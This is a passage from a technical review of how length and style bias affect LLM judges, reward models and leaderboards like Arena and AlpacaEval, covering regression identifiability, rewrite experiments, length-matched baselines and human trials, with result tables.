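This threshold is called the E-value. Completeness would be enough if complete answers were 2.03 times as common among Claude's answers as among the Snorkel model's answers of the same length, and if they won 2.03 times as often as incomplete ones. If one number is smaller than 2.03, the other has to be larger. If b is 3, as in the invented example, a would have to be at least 1.63.

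A collider bias as strong as the one in the invented example could therefore account for most, but not all, of Claude's lead. Dividing 40.4% by 1.29 leaves 31.4%, slightly above the Snorkel model's 30.0%. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 had a length-controlled win rate of 30.2%, only 0.2 points above the Snorkel model's. The E-value for that lead is 1.09, so a very weak hidden cause could reverse the order.

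Moderate leads are also vulnerable. Win rates of 55% and 50% have a ratio of 1.1, for which *Outcome-wide longitudinal designs for causal inference* (2018) gives an E-value of 1.43. At the same length, one model's answers could plausibly be complete 1.43 times as often as another's if one of the models writes at length only when it has a lot to say.

The E-value describes the worst case, so a hidden cause of that strength could have a much smaller effect. It also takes the two win rates as given, without allowing for error in the shape of the regression's length curve or for the small number of answers near the baseline's length. Repeating the calculation with the end of the confidence interval nearest to 1 accounts for chance variation. Ding and VanderWeele do this for a genetic variant that seems to raise the risk of lung cancer by routes other than smoking. The estimated ratio of 1.72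 has an E-value of 2.83, but the lower limit of 1.34 has an E-value of 2.02.

*Strategies to investigate and mitigate collider bias* describes a similar method for selection, using bounds by Smith and VanderWeele. The analyst must specify how strongly a hidden variable affects both the outcome and selection into the data. When some answers are unrated, this requires assuming how much an obvious mistake affects both the chance that an answer gets a vote and the chance that it loses that vote.

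a and b can't be determined from the votes alone, and Xu and colleagues show that hidden causes are not the only difficulty. But an evaluator could have people label a few hundred answers of similar length from each model for completeness, without telling them which model wrote each one. If completeness were only 1.1 times as common in one model's answers, the difference in completeness could not explain a ratio of win rates greater than 1.1, however much voters cared about it.

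## Why comparisons alone may not separate style from quality

Suppose an evaluator has 30 candidate answers to one question and wants to keep the best five. A cheap judge compares the answers in pairs, and the evaluator suspects that the judge favours elaborate ones. Leaderboards adjust for style by adding a style term to the Bradley-Terry regression, but Xu and colleagues prove that this can't work when the regression gives every answer its own score. The comparisons then contain no information about how much of an answer's success comes from its style. This holds even if there are no hidden common causes and the judge follows the regression's formula exactly.

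### The proof

The regression in question is

P(judge prefers A) = logistic(quality A − quality B + c × (style A − style B) + position effect)

Each answer has one fixed style value, for example 1 if it is elaborate and 0 if it is terse. The coefficient c measures how strongly the judge favours elaboration.

For any number δ, we can raise every answer's quality by δ × style and lower the style coefficient c by δ without changing any predicted vote. In a comparison of A and B, the quality difference rises by δ × (style A − style B) and the style term falls by the same amount, so their sum stays the same.

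For example, suppose an elaborate answer beats a terse one 73% of the time, after averaging over both orders. That corresponds to a log-odds of 1, and all three of these explanations fit it equally well:

| Explanation | Quality advantage of the elaborate answer | Judge's bias (c) | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge likes elaboration | 0 | 1 | 73% |
| The elaborate answer is better | 1 | 0 | 73% |
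| The elaborate answer is worse, and the judge is very biased | −1 | 2 | 73% |

A quantity is **identified** if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it uniquely. Here the comparisons identify only each answer's apparent quality, which is quality + c × style, up to an arbitrary zero point.

Comparisons can still rank answers within each style. When both answers are elaborate or both are terse, style cancels out, so the verdicts show which is better. But they don't show how much better or worse in quality the elaborate answers are, as a group, than the terse ones.

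The position effect doesn't have this problem. The same answer appears first in some comparisons and second in others, so position isn't a fixed property of the answer.

Xu and colleagues say that the mathematics would not surprise a psychometrician. Fan, Hou and Yu (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification of MLE for Entity Ranking with Covariates*, found the same ambiguity in a general method for ranking things with known features, such as universities or basketball teams. Their answer is unique only because they require the part of the scores not explained by the features to be uncorrelated with them.

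### Zero nats in 48 pools

Xu and colleagues also checked the result on verdicts from four open-weight judges. For each of several values of c, they found the qualities and position effect that best fitted the verdicts, and recorded how probable the fitted regression made those verdicts. If the verdicts carried any information about c, some values would fit better than others.

Such differences are measured in nats, and an advantage of one nat means that the verdicts are about 2.7 times as probable. In all 48 pools of answers, the best value of c had an advantage of 0.0000 nats over the worst. The result was the same for the smallest pools, which had 16 answers and 240 ordered comparisons, as for the largest, which had 80 answers and 6,320 comparisons.

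The proof guarantees this result, so the check is mainly useful for showing how easily an analyst could miss the problem. An earlier version of the test changed c without refitting the qualities. The fit got much worse, which looks like evidence about c, but it got worse only because the qualities could not change to compensate.

### What determines the reported coefficient

Software will still report a value for c if the analyst supplies a prior, a statement of which values are plausible before seeing the data. The prior that Xu and colleagues examine treats every quality and c as independent and probably close to zero. Among all the combinations that fit the verdicts equally well, the software reports the one that the prior makes most probable. If the apparent qualities are known precisely, that value is

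c = λ × N × covariance(apparent quality, style) / (λ × N × variance(style) + 1/τ²)

N is the number of answers, λ measures how strongly the prior pulls the qualities towards zero, and 1/τ² does the same for c.

In the main experiments, N is 30, about half the answers are elaborate, λ is 1 and 1/τ² is 0.1. With these values, the formula gives about 0.99 times the gap in average apparent quality between elaborate and terse answers. The correction therefore subtracts almost the whole gap, whether elaborate answers win because the judge is biased or because they are better. This amounts to assuming that the two groups are equally good on average. With a prior that holds c closer to zero, the correction subtracts less, but only because it assumes that more of the gap reflects a real difference in quality.

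This also explains why a much simpler method, which removes the part of the raw scores that length predicts, had the same accuracy as the full regression once all the comparisons were included.

### Why leaderboards can estimate a coefficient

Arena scores each model rather than each answer. Because a model's answers vary in length, the effect of length can be separated from the model's score. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains that the effect of playing at home can be separated from a team's score in the same way, because the same team plays both home and away. This doesn't work for a feature that never changes, such as a player's height, which merges into the player's score.

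Arena's length coefficient therefore does depend on the votes. *RSI Arena* reported finite intervals for the same kind of coefficient, which would not have been possible if the likelihood were flat. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends this type of regression, with one ability parameter per model and extra terms for position, length, and a judge's affinity for particular models.

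But estimating the coefficient isn't the same as estimating the effect of style. For that, a model's longer and shorter answers must not differ in unmeasured quality. Suppose that they do, and that an answer's quality is

quality = model's score + q × length + differences unrelated to length

The regression then estimates c + q. The coefficient of 0.249 that Li and colleagues published could be entirely a taste for length, or a taste of 0.049 plus a quality difference of 0.2. The votes fit both explanations equally well, for the same reason as in the proof. In the second case, about 35 of the 43 points that the adjustment subtracts from a model with a length advantage of one standard deviation would be credit for better answers. In the example of the wordy and terse models, the whole length coefficient came from a difference in quality.

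Epidemiologists face a similar limit when they compare siblings. *Generalizability and effect measure modification in sibling comparison studies* explains that such a comparison controls for everything siblings share, including unmeasured causes. Giving each model its own score similarly removes the model's stable traits from the style estimate. In the French arena's votes, Zilinskas and colleagues found that a one-standard-deviation advantage in bold text was associated with 29.1% higher odds of winning when they ignored model identity and 11.0% higher odds when they included it. They warn that even the smaller figure isn't a causal effect within models.

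Sibling comparisons can't remove confounding from causes that siblings don't share. *Associations Between General and Specific Psychopathology Factors and 10-Year Clinically Relevant Outcomes* notes that they can even amplify it, because they use only siblings who differ. Leaderboards could have a similar problem. Once the regression has accounted for each model's habits, much of the remaining variation in length may reflect how much information the model could provide for a particular prompt, which probably affects quality too.

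An analyst can also get an estimate just from the shape of the formula. The proof requires the style term to be a plain difference, but Arena divides the difference in length by the sum of the lengths. For answers of 100, 200 and 400 tokens, this fraction is 1/3 for each neighbouring pair and 3/5 for the outer pair. The two neighbouring fractions add up to 2/3 rather than 3/5, so the two changes in the proof no longer cancel exactly. A regression with one score per answer would then produce a length coefficient without any prior, but all the information about that coefficient would come from the assumption that the effect of length follows this exact curve.

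### Fifteen judges when style is irrelevant

Xu and colleagues built a test in which elaborate and terse answers were about equally good. Each of the 30 answers described the Moon in six statements drawn from a bank of 12 true and 12 false ones. Quality was the number of true statements minus the number of false ones, and five answers were entirely true. In about half of the answers, every statement had an extra clause that sounded authoritative but added no information. The judges compared every pair in both orders.

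The score is recall, the share of the five best answers that appear in the ranking's top five. "Pools" is the number of separate sets of 30 answers.

| Judge | Pools | Reported c | Recall without correction | Recall with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 | +1.78 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B | 10 | +1.45 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3 | +1.32 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
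| DeepSeek-chat | 5 | +1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o mini | 5 | +0.98 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Phi-4 | 10 | +0.34 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Seven stronger judges | 1–3 each | +0.05 to +0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | −0.50 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 5 | −0.98 | 0.12 | 0.08 |

The correction helped five cheap judges a lot. The gains were statistically significant for Llama and Qwen, but the other three judges had too few pools for the test to reach significance. Without the correction, more comparisons didn't improve the rankings, which settled on the wrong five answers.

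The seven stronger judges, which include GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8, already found all five of the best answers, so the correction could not improve their choices. They may still be biased. A judge that can identify false statements about the Moon can rank these answers correctly despite a slight bias toward elaborate answers, but the same bias could affect its rankings on questions where errors are harder to spot.

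Correcting a judge that doesn't need it makes it perform worse. Claude Haiku 4.5, which slightly preferred terse answers, did a little worse with the correction. In a simulation with an unbiased judge, the correction lowered recall from 0.86 to 0.79.

The effect of extra text also depends on what kind it is. When the content was the same, GPT-4o mini always chose the elaborate version, but it penalized answers padded with obvious filler.

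### When elaborate answers really are better

The uncorrected ranking overrates elaborate answers by the judge's bias, and the corrected ranking underrates them by their true average advantage. As a rough rule, the correction should therefore make the ranking more accurate when the bias is larger than the true advantage and less accurate when it is smaller.

Simulations by Xu and colleagues fit this reasoning. As they raised the correlation between quality and style, the benefit of the correction shrank steadily and then became a loss. The correlation at which it became a loss was 0.22 for a weakly biased judge (c = 0.5) and 0.60 for a strongly biased one (c = 3). This threshold also rose from 0.22 with 15 answers to 0.52 with 60, but hardly depended on the strength of the prior. No general threshold therefore applies to new tasks, and an evaluator can't calculate the correlation without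 some trusted measure of quality.

Results on existing datasets were mixed. The LLMBar rows in the table show agreement with the correct choice, and the other two show recall of the best items.

| Dataset | Source of the correct answer | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, Neighbor | Experts | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| LLMBar, Manual | Experts | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| LLMBar, Natural | Experts | 0.94 | 0.93 |
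| SummEval | Human ratings of summaries | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Nectar | GPT-4's rankings | 0.58 | 0.52 |

*Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduces LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of answers in which one follows the instruction and the other doesn't. In the 134 Neighbor pairs, a weak model answered the instruction, while a stronger model or a person answered a similar but different one, so the wrong answer often looks more polished. Zeng and colleagues also discarded pairs on which most verdicts from ChatGPT-based judges were right.

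Xu and colleagues used the correct choices to fit this correction, so the jump from 0.58 to 0.86 is not evidence that comparisons alone can reveal a judge's bias. The correction may also do little more than favor shorter answers. The correct answer is the longer one in only 13% of Neighbor pairs, so a rule that ignored the judge and always chose the shorter answer would be right about 87% of the time.

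On SummEval, longer summaries tended to get higher human ratings, so removing the effect of length removed real information about quality. The loss on Nectar is harder to interpret because the correct answers come from GPT-4, which rates detailed answers higher. The correction could have removed information about quality or a bias the two judges share.

### A few trusted labels

Xu and colleagues propose using a small set of trusted comparisons to decide whether to correct the ranking. The evaluator gets labels for some pairs from people or a strong judge, then checks whether the corrected ranking agrees with those labels at least as well as the uncorrected one. If it doesn't, the evaluator keeps the uncorrected ranking.

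They tested this gate on 60 pools and five judges, redrawing the labels 100 times per pool.

| Trusted labels | Correction allowed where it should be | Correction allowed where it shouldn't be | Recall where correction should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22% | 2 of 6,000 decisions | 0.67 |
| 10 | 34% | 0 | 0.70 |
| 20 | 49% | 0 | 0.73 |
| 40 | 59% | 0 | 0.76 |
| 60 | 51% | 0 | 0.74 |

With ten or more labels, the gate never allowed a harmful correction. But repeated draws from one pool aren't independent, so this counts as zero errors in 60 pools rather than 6,000 decisions. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is therefore 6.0%, which may be too low if different judges saw the same sets of answers, as they did in the main experiment.

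The gate is safe mainly because it often withholds the correction. Even with 40 labels, it blocked the correction in 41% of cases where it would have been appropriate. Recall was 0.76, compared with 0.85 if the evaluator had always corrected those pools.

Forty labels cover 9% of the pairs in a pool of 30. At July 2026 prices, they cost about 14 cents from a strong judge, ten times the 1.4 cents for the cheap judge's own comparisons. If one decision serves 100 similar pools, the labels and comparisons together cost 1.5 cents per pool, versus 28 cents for using GPT-5.1 throughout. Xu and colleagues put recall at 0.89 for the cheap option and 0.93 for GPT-5.1, but the 0.89 applies only when the gate allows the correction.

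Spreading the cost this way assumes that style and quality have the same relationship in every pool. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how a related shortcut can fail. Fiedler used labelled answers to correct for judges' errors in marking answers right or wrong. When one model's labels were used to correct for errors on both models, a corrected comparison on biology questions confidently favoured the wrong model, because the judges were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones for one model than for the other.

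The labels must also be free of the bias being corrected. If the strong judge favors elaboration as the cheap judge does, the uncorrected ranking will agree with the labels better than the corrected one, and the gate will tend to leave the bias in place.

### The same content at two lengths

The second remedy changes what the judge compares. Xu and colleagues wrote each set of statements in both a terse and an elaborate version and gave the two versions a single quality score in the regression. When they meet, quality cancels:

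P(judge prefers the elaborate version) = logistic(c + position effect)

Showing the pair in both orders separates the position effect from c. If the judge then prefers the elaborate version with a log-odds of 1, c must be 1, because the two versions have the same quality by assumption. The exchange in the proof is no longer possible, because raising the elaborate version's quality by δ would also raise the terse version's quality, and the predicted vote between them would change.

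The table shows how much information the verdicts contained about c, measured as the difference in fit between the best and worst values of c within one unit of the estimate. Both columns use the same verdicts and differ only in the regression.

| Sets of statements | Separate quality for each version | Shared quality for both versions |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0000 nats | 10.8 nats |
| 15 | 0.0000 nats | 30.8 nats |
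| 25 | 0.0000 nats | 75.3 nats |
| 40 | 0.0000 nats | 172.7 nats |

The verdicts are about 10⁷⁵ times less probable under the worst value of c than under the best, a log-likelihood difference of 172.7 nats, so the regression can now estimate c without a prior. Adding a prior on quality still pulls the estimate away from that value, by 0.66 on average at the strongest setting tested and by 0.09 at the weakest. This is ordinary shrinkage, which an evaluator can reduce by weakening the prior or collecting more data.

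The extra information depends on the assumption that both versions are equally good. That assumption is reasonable when the added clauses are designed to have no content, but harder to defend when a longer explanation makes an answer clearer. The estimate is also specific to the kind of elaboration tested, so an evaluator who uses it to correct ordinary answers has to assume that the judge responds in the same way to the extra words in those answers.

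An evaluator who controls how the answers are written can avoid estimating c by making them equally long. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, a fixed word budget cut the longer summary's share of wins from 74% to 57%, but the judge no longer saw the summaries the models would usually write.

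## Experiments that change style and hold content fixed

Researchers using regression rely on the lengths that models happened to write, but in an experiment they can set the length themselves. If a coin flip decides whether voters see a model's original answer or a longer version of it, any difference in win rate between the two versions is due to the edit or to chance, not to a hidden common cause of length and votes.

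Changing an answer's length and nothing else is difficult. A language model that lengthens an answer may also correct its spelling, change its tone, or add facts and mistakes.

*One Bias After Another* used a language model to rewrite solutions to school mathematics problems at two to three times their length while keeping the same final answer. It then tested whether five reward models scored a correct solution above an incorrect one. The table shows how often they did.

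| Reward model | Correct solution is concise | Correct solution is verbose |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

DeBERTa did much better when the correct solution was verbose, and the other four did worse. Those four may penalize length, or the rewriting may have made the solutions less clear or introduced errors. A single rewrite can't separate these explanations.

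### Rewriting an answer twice

In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) account for the side effects of rewriting by comparing two rewritten versions with each other, not with the original. Some surgical trials use a sham operation for the same reason, so that both groups of patients go through the anaesthetic and the incision but only one gets the treatment.

For an answer that is already long, the method has three steps:

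1. A language model rewrites the answer to be shorter, with an instruction to change nothing else.
2. The language model rewrites the short version to be longer again.
3. The reward model scores both rewrites, and the researcher subtracts the short version's score from the long version's.

A short answer goes through the same steps in the opposite direction. The two estimates are

effect for a long original = reward(shortened, then lengthened) − reward(shortened)

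effect for a short original = reward(lengthened) − reward(lengthened, then shortened)

The overall effect is the average over all the answers. Reber and colleagues also report separate averages for long and short original answers, because a reward model may respond differently to lengthening a short answer than to shortening a long one.

They prove that the estimate is correct on average under two assumptions:

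- The rewriter's side effects follow the same distribution in both directions. For example, it is as likely to fix a typo when it lengthens an answer as when it shortens one.
- The reward is a sum of two parts, one that depends on length and the unchanged content, and one that depends on the side effects.

Under the second assumption, the difference between the two rewrites is the effect of length plus the difference between their side effects. The difference in side effects averages zero under the first assumption.

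To test the method, the researchers needed an attribute whose true effect they knew, so they chose whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should make no difference to a reward model. They then added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel. GPT-4o, which rewrote the reviews, also corrected typos without being asked. One misspelled review scored −7.6, then −5.6 after GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, and −5.6 again after a second rewrite restored the initial vowel.

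One rewrite: −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0

Two rewrites: −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0

With one rewrite, the penalty for typos looked like a penalty for vowels. This false penalty grew with the number of typos, both in the one-rewrite estimate and in a simple comparison of average scores. The two-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

In a second test, the "reward model" was a classifier that scores how positive a text is, so length should again have little effect. The researchers selected about 9,000 film reviews and varied how strongly length correlated with positive sentiment. At the extreme, every positive review was long and every negative one was short. The simple comparison then showed a large effect of length, while the estimate from two rewrites still showed almost none.

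Reber and colleagues also applied the method to leading reward models. Long answers scored much higher than short ones on average, but the effect of length estimated with two rewrites was much smaller. They suggest that the length bias others have reported may be mainly an artifact of such simple comparisons. For example, NCSOFT designed a reward model to correct several biases in an earlier one, including a preference for length, but the improvement was smaller than it appeared in the simple comparison.

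This finding applies most directly to raw tallies, such as the 72% of votes that went to the longer answer in *RSI Arena*, and less to the length coefficients of leaderboards.

The first assumption is also least plausible for length. A rewriter fixes typos whether it is lengthening or shortening an answer, but it tends to add content when lengthening and remove it when shortening. Neither test covers this case, because whether a review starts with a vowel is unrelated to how much content it has, and extra facts should have little effect on a sentiment classifier's score.

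The paper lists the scores of eight randomly chosen answers from ELI5, a set of questions that ask for simple explanations. The averages below come from those scores, which range from 0.08 to 0.17.

| Original answer | Number | Effect of length, one rewrite | Effect of length, two rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 4 | +0.029 | +0.004 |
| Long | 4 | +0.009 | 0.000 |
| All | 8 | +0.019 | +0.002 |

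The effect almost disappears with two rewrites, but general polishing can't be the whole reason, because polishing should raise the scores of all the answers. The short answers gained 0.025 on average after being lengthened and shortened again, but the long ones lost 0.009 after being shortened and lengthened again.

Two explanations fit this pattern. The second rewrite may have restored the length but not the original content, so that a short answer kept some facts from its longer version. The two rewrites would then have similar content at different lengths, which is the comparison we want. Or the second rewrite may not have fully restored the length, in which case the two versions differed less than intended and the estimate is too small. Word counts for both rewrites would help distinguish these explanations, but eight answers are too few to decide between them.

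He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, use a different safeguard. They start with two answers that a reward model scored differently and a proposed reason for the difference, such as a concrete example in the higher-scoring answer. A language model adds this feature to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The proposed reason passes only if the first edit raises the reward and the second lowers it. If the edits merely polished the text, they would tend to raise the reward both times, and the proposed reason would fail.

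For one reward model, only 36% of the reasons that GPT-4o proposed passed both parts of the test. The researchers then trained other models on results from such tests, and the best reached 48%. Many plausible explanations of a reward model's preferences are therefore wrong, or at least fail this kind of editing test.

### Is it length or information?

Hu and colleagues began with a theory of why long answers win, in which an answer's quality is the sum of two parts. "Desirability" covers qualities such as correctness and consistency, and doesn't depend on length. "Information mass" is the amount of information in the answer, which they measure with a form of entropy.

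In one experiment, GPT-4 Turbo answered AlpacaEval's instructions in several ways, and a GPT-4 Turbo judge compared the results with its usual answers. One version gave the usual answer three times in a row, adding length but no information, and it won less than half the time. Answers with flawed logic or unrelated detail also lost, although their information scores were similar to those of the usual answers. When the prompt asked only for more or less detail, detailed answers beat the usual ones and concise answers lost to them.

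Hu and colleagues conclude that length matters mainly because longer answers carry more information. The repeated answers show that this judge doesn't reward every kind of extra length, but a judge could penalize obvious repetition and still reward subtler padding. The prompts for more or less detail changed length and information together, so their results can't separate the effects of the two.

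In another of their experiments, a useful test of length control, GPT-4 Turbo answered every instruction at five requested lengths. The judge compared each set with the model's usual answers, which averaged 364 words.

| Requested words | Average words | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–200 | 146 | 20.7% | 43.8% |
| 200–400 | 355 | 47.3% | 47.4% |
| 400–600 | 541 | 62.6% | 51.0% |
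| 600–800 | 708 | 71.2% | 54.3% |
| 800–1,000 | 913 | 67.0% | 36.2% |

The 50-point rise from the first row to the fourth is the effect of asking for longer answers, including any content that came with the extra words. The model's general ability and the difficulty of the prompts cannot explain it, because the same model answered the same instructions each time.

If the requests had changed only length, a perfect adjustment would give 50% in every row. The length-controlled win rate stays within about 6 points of 50% in the first four rows, then drops to 36.2% in the last. Answers in the last row may really be worse, since the raw win rate falls too. But they are also about 550 words longer than the baseline's on average, so the regression may be extrapolating.

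### What a length-matched baseline measures

Hu and colleagues used AdapAlpaca, their benchmark with length-matched baseline answers, to check whether direct preference optimization improves models or only makes their answers longer. They tested TÜLU 2, a family of open models, before and after this training. The training lengthened the average answer by about 80 words.

| Model size | Gain against the usual baseline | Gain against the matched baseline |
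|---|---|---|
| 7B | 4.7 points | 3.2 points |
| 13B | 6.5 points | 5.1 points |
| 70B | 8.3 points | 7.0 points |

Between 68% and 84% of the gain remained, so the training seems to have improved the answers, not just lengthened them. But the matching is only to within a 200-word range, so an answer that grows from 100 words to 180 still faces the same baseline answer and can keep part of its length advantage.

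Matching also brought the judge's win rates closer to those from human raters. Twenty-five people, all professionals or researchers in the technology industry, rated answers from three models under three prompts. The judge's win rates differed from theirs by 2.3 to 5.4 points with the usual baseline, but by less than 1.2 points with the matched one.

Matching evaluates a model's answers at the lengths the model produced, whereas regression evaluates them at the baseline's length. Matching therefore requires no predictions about lengths the model never produces, but it does require baseline answers at every length, which the evaluator can request.

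It also changes the result for the wordy and terse models that were equally good but seemed unequal after adjustment for length. If the baseline's answers are complete half the time at every requested length, both models win 50% of their comparisons. The collider bias disappears because every answer counts once and the length of a baseline answer is unrelated to whether it is complete.

In practice, long baseline answers are probably more complete than short ones. If 70% of the long ones and 30% of the short ones are complete, the wordy model wins 45% of its comparisons and the terse model wins 55%. The two models give complete answers equally often, but the wordy model writes more long answers, so it is compared more often with the long baseline answers, which are harder to beat. These scores are reasonable for someone who wants to save reading time, but someone who cares only about completeness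 has no reason to prefer either model.

### Summaries with a fixed word budget

Matching changes only the baseline, but *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* describes an experiment that controlled the length of both competitors. Four open-weight models summarized 200 science articles from *The Guardian*. Four judging set-ups compared the summaries, and one of them used a model that was also a summarizer.

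After the judges had compared the first drafts, the researchers set each summary a target of 10% of its article's length and accepted anything from 9% to 11%. A program counted the words and gave the model the size of any miss, and the model tried again. Only four of the 800 summaries were still outside the accepted range after 100 attempts.

| Measure | First drafts | With word budget |
|---|---|---|
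| Longer summary's share of decided pairs | 74% | 57% |
| Average length advantage of the winner | 13–14 words | About 1 word |
| Correlation between length difference and verdict | 0.25 | 0.16 |

The fall from 74% to 57% doesn't measure bias alone. The median first draft from one summarizer, GLM-4.5-Air, was 23% of the target length, so these drafts probably left out much of what the other summaries covered. Judges may have been right to prefer the longer summary in many of these pairs. The budget then gave GLM-4.5-Air's summaries room for more content, and the feedback on short drafts suggested adding important details.

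A preference for length also probably doesn't explain all of the remaining 57%, because the winner was only about one word longer on average. Models that filled more of their budget could also have written better summaries, and the correlation doesn't separate length from quality.

The order of the summaries strongly affected the judges' choices even after length control. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. When it had to pick a winner, it chose the same position both times in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt. Judges usually favored the summary next to the article. In a version that scored four qualities separately, allowing ties and having judges analyze each summary before comparing together reduced disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65%.

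The experiment had no human raters, so it can't show whether length control brought the judges closer to people's preferences. The word count also doesn't guarantee that repeated revisions preserved a summary's content. The number of revisions barely correlated with the judges' preferences, which is some evidence that revising did not itself distort the results.

### Trials with human voters

When Li and colleagues introduced style control in August 2024, they announced plans for "prospective randomized trials to assess the effect of length, markdown, and more". Arena's 2025 post on tone still described the analysis as observational, and its list of future work included other emotional and psychological features of style but no trial. Other researchers have since run smaller experiments on people.

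In *When More Words Say Less*, Kapur, Hawkins and Kreiss (2026) tested whether people notice padding in image descriptions. GPT-4o-mini wrote two longer versions of each short, human-written caption. One rephrased the caption at greater length, and the other added details from other people's captions of the same image. A padded caption might describe three girls "engaged in the activity of playing a video game", while the informative one mentions the Nintendo Wii and its steering wheels.

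Thirty participants chose between padded and informative captions of similar length, and they clearly preferred the informative ones. Differences in word frequency and reading difficulty didn't explain the result. People can therefore tell padding from information in a caption of a sentence or two, which takes seconds to check. Telling them apart is harder in a long answer about a subject like tax law.

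*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested much longer texts, with lawyers as judges. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers to 30 legal tasks under prompts that asked for excellent, good or intermediate work. In 1,530 comparisons, lawyers chose the answer that was meant to be better 66.9% of the time. But the answer meant to be better was also longer in 99.3% of the comparisons, so adjusting for length was practically impossible.

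The size of the length difference didn't reveal an effect of length either. Lawyers chose the better answer 64% of the time when the difference was smallest and 66% when it was largest, so an analyst could easily have concluded that length didn't matter.

The researchers then reversed the length difference. They kept each excellent answer and had the model rewrite the weaker one so that it was longer than the excellent answer by about as many words as it had been shorter. If the excellent answer had 1,400 words and the weaker one 1,000, the new version had about 1,800. Twelve of the lawyers returned and made 300 comparisons.

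| Comparison | Excellent answer wins, original lengths | Excellent answer wins, lengths reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent against intermediate | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Excellent against good | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| All | 70.3% | 43.7% |

To estimate how much of the original advantage came from length, Yang and colleagues assume that the reversal changed the sign of the length effect and nothing else:

original win rate = 50% + other advantages + length effect

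reversed win rate = 50% + other advantages − length effect

Solving these gives an effect of 13.3 points for length and 7.0 points for other advantages. Length thus accounts for about 66% of the excellent answers' original lead, with a wide 95% interval of about 44% to 94%.

The bigger problem is that the new answers may contain more useful analysis, as the researchers acknowledge. A length effect of only 5 points would fit the same win rates if the extra material turned the excellent answer's 15-point advantage in substance into a deficit of about 1 point. The experiment shows that a longer version of a weaker answer can reverse lawyers' preferences, but not that the lawyers made a mistake.

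The lawyers also saw the original pairs before the reversed pairs, so the order of the two conditions was not random. Some of the change could come from rereading a familiar answer or from a shift in how the lawyers judged. Having a group judge the original pairs twice would have measured this.

### Cost, realism and a possible trial on Arena

The designs differ in what they cost and in how closely the texts resemble what users normally see.

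| Design | Cost | Realism | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting twice, Reber and colleagues | About $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice | Low, because only rewritten text enters the comparison | A reward model's response to length, if side effects are alike in both directions |
| Length-matched baseline, Hu and colleagues | Five baseline answers per instruction, reusable for every tested model | High for the tested model, whose answers stay as written | How good a model's answers are for their length |
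| Word budget for summaries | On average 1.4 to 5.1 rounds per summary, depending on the model | High for tasks that come with a word limit, lower for open-ended ones | Which model does better at that length |
| Reversed lengths, Yang and colleagues | Roughly 10 hours of lawyers' time for 300 comparisons | Fairly high, with expert readers and realistic tasks | The combined effect of extra length and the content that comes with it |

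The figure for lawyers' time assumes that each comparison took 1.9 minutes, the median in the original study. Yang and colleagues value that time at $125 or $1,000 an hour, depending on how they recruited the lawyer, so 300 comparisons would cost between $1,200 and $9,600.

Arena could easily run a much larger trial. It could rewrite an answer twice, as in RATE, and ask visitors to choose between the longer and the shorter rewrite, so that both versions would have the rewriter's polish. Arena's 2024 length coefficient implies that an answer with a length advantage of one standard deviation wins about 56% of otherwise even contests. About 510 decisive votes would give an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size, and about 4,900 would give the same chance of detecting an effect of 2 percentage points. Both numbers are a small fraction of the votes Arena has already collected.

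Someone would still have to check that the two rewrites contain the same facts, and the votes couldn't count towards the ranking, because no competing model wrote those texts. A trial of formatting would be simpler, because Arena could show the same answer with and without its headings and bold type, without rewriting the text.

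## Whether adjusted rankings track quality better

Adjusting for style nearly always changes a ranking, but the change alone doesn't show which ranking tracks quality better. Researchers have looked for outside evidence in other human votes, tests with right answers, and how well the adjusted score resists gaming.

### Votes as a yardstick for votes

The best-known argument for the length-controlled win rate is that it raised AlpacaEval's correlation with Arena's ranking from 0.94 to 0.98. But Arena did not adjust for style at the time, and length also influences its visitors' votes. A judge's ranking therefore matches Arena's best when length affects the judge's choices exactly as much as it affects the visitors', rather than when it has no effect.

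In an invented example, models vary equally in substance and length, and the two are unrelated. Arena's scores equal substance + 0.5 × length, and the judge's equal substance + length.

| Adjustment to the judge | Judge's weight on length | Correlation with Arena |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.95 |
| Removes half the effect of length | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| Removes the whole effect | 0 | 0.89 |

The rise to 0.98 suggests that the adjusted judge predicts Arena's votes better, which is useful to anyone who wants a cheap substitute for those votes. The rise is weak evidence that the effect of length is gone, because a perfect adjustment would look worse on this measure than no adjustment.

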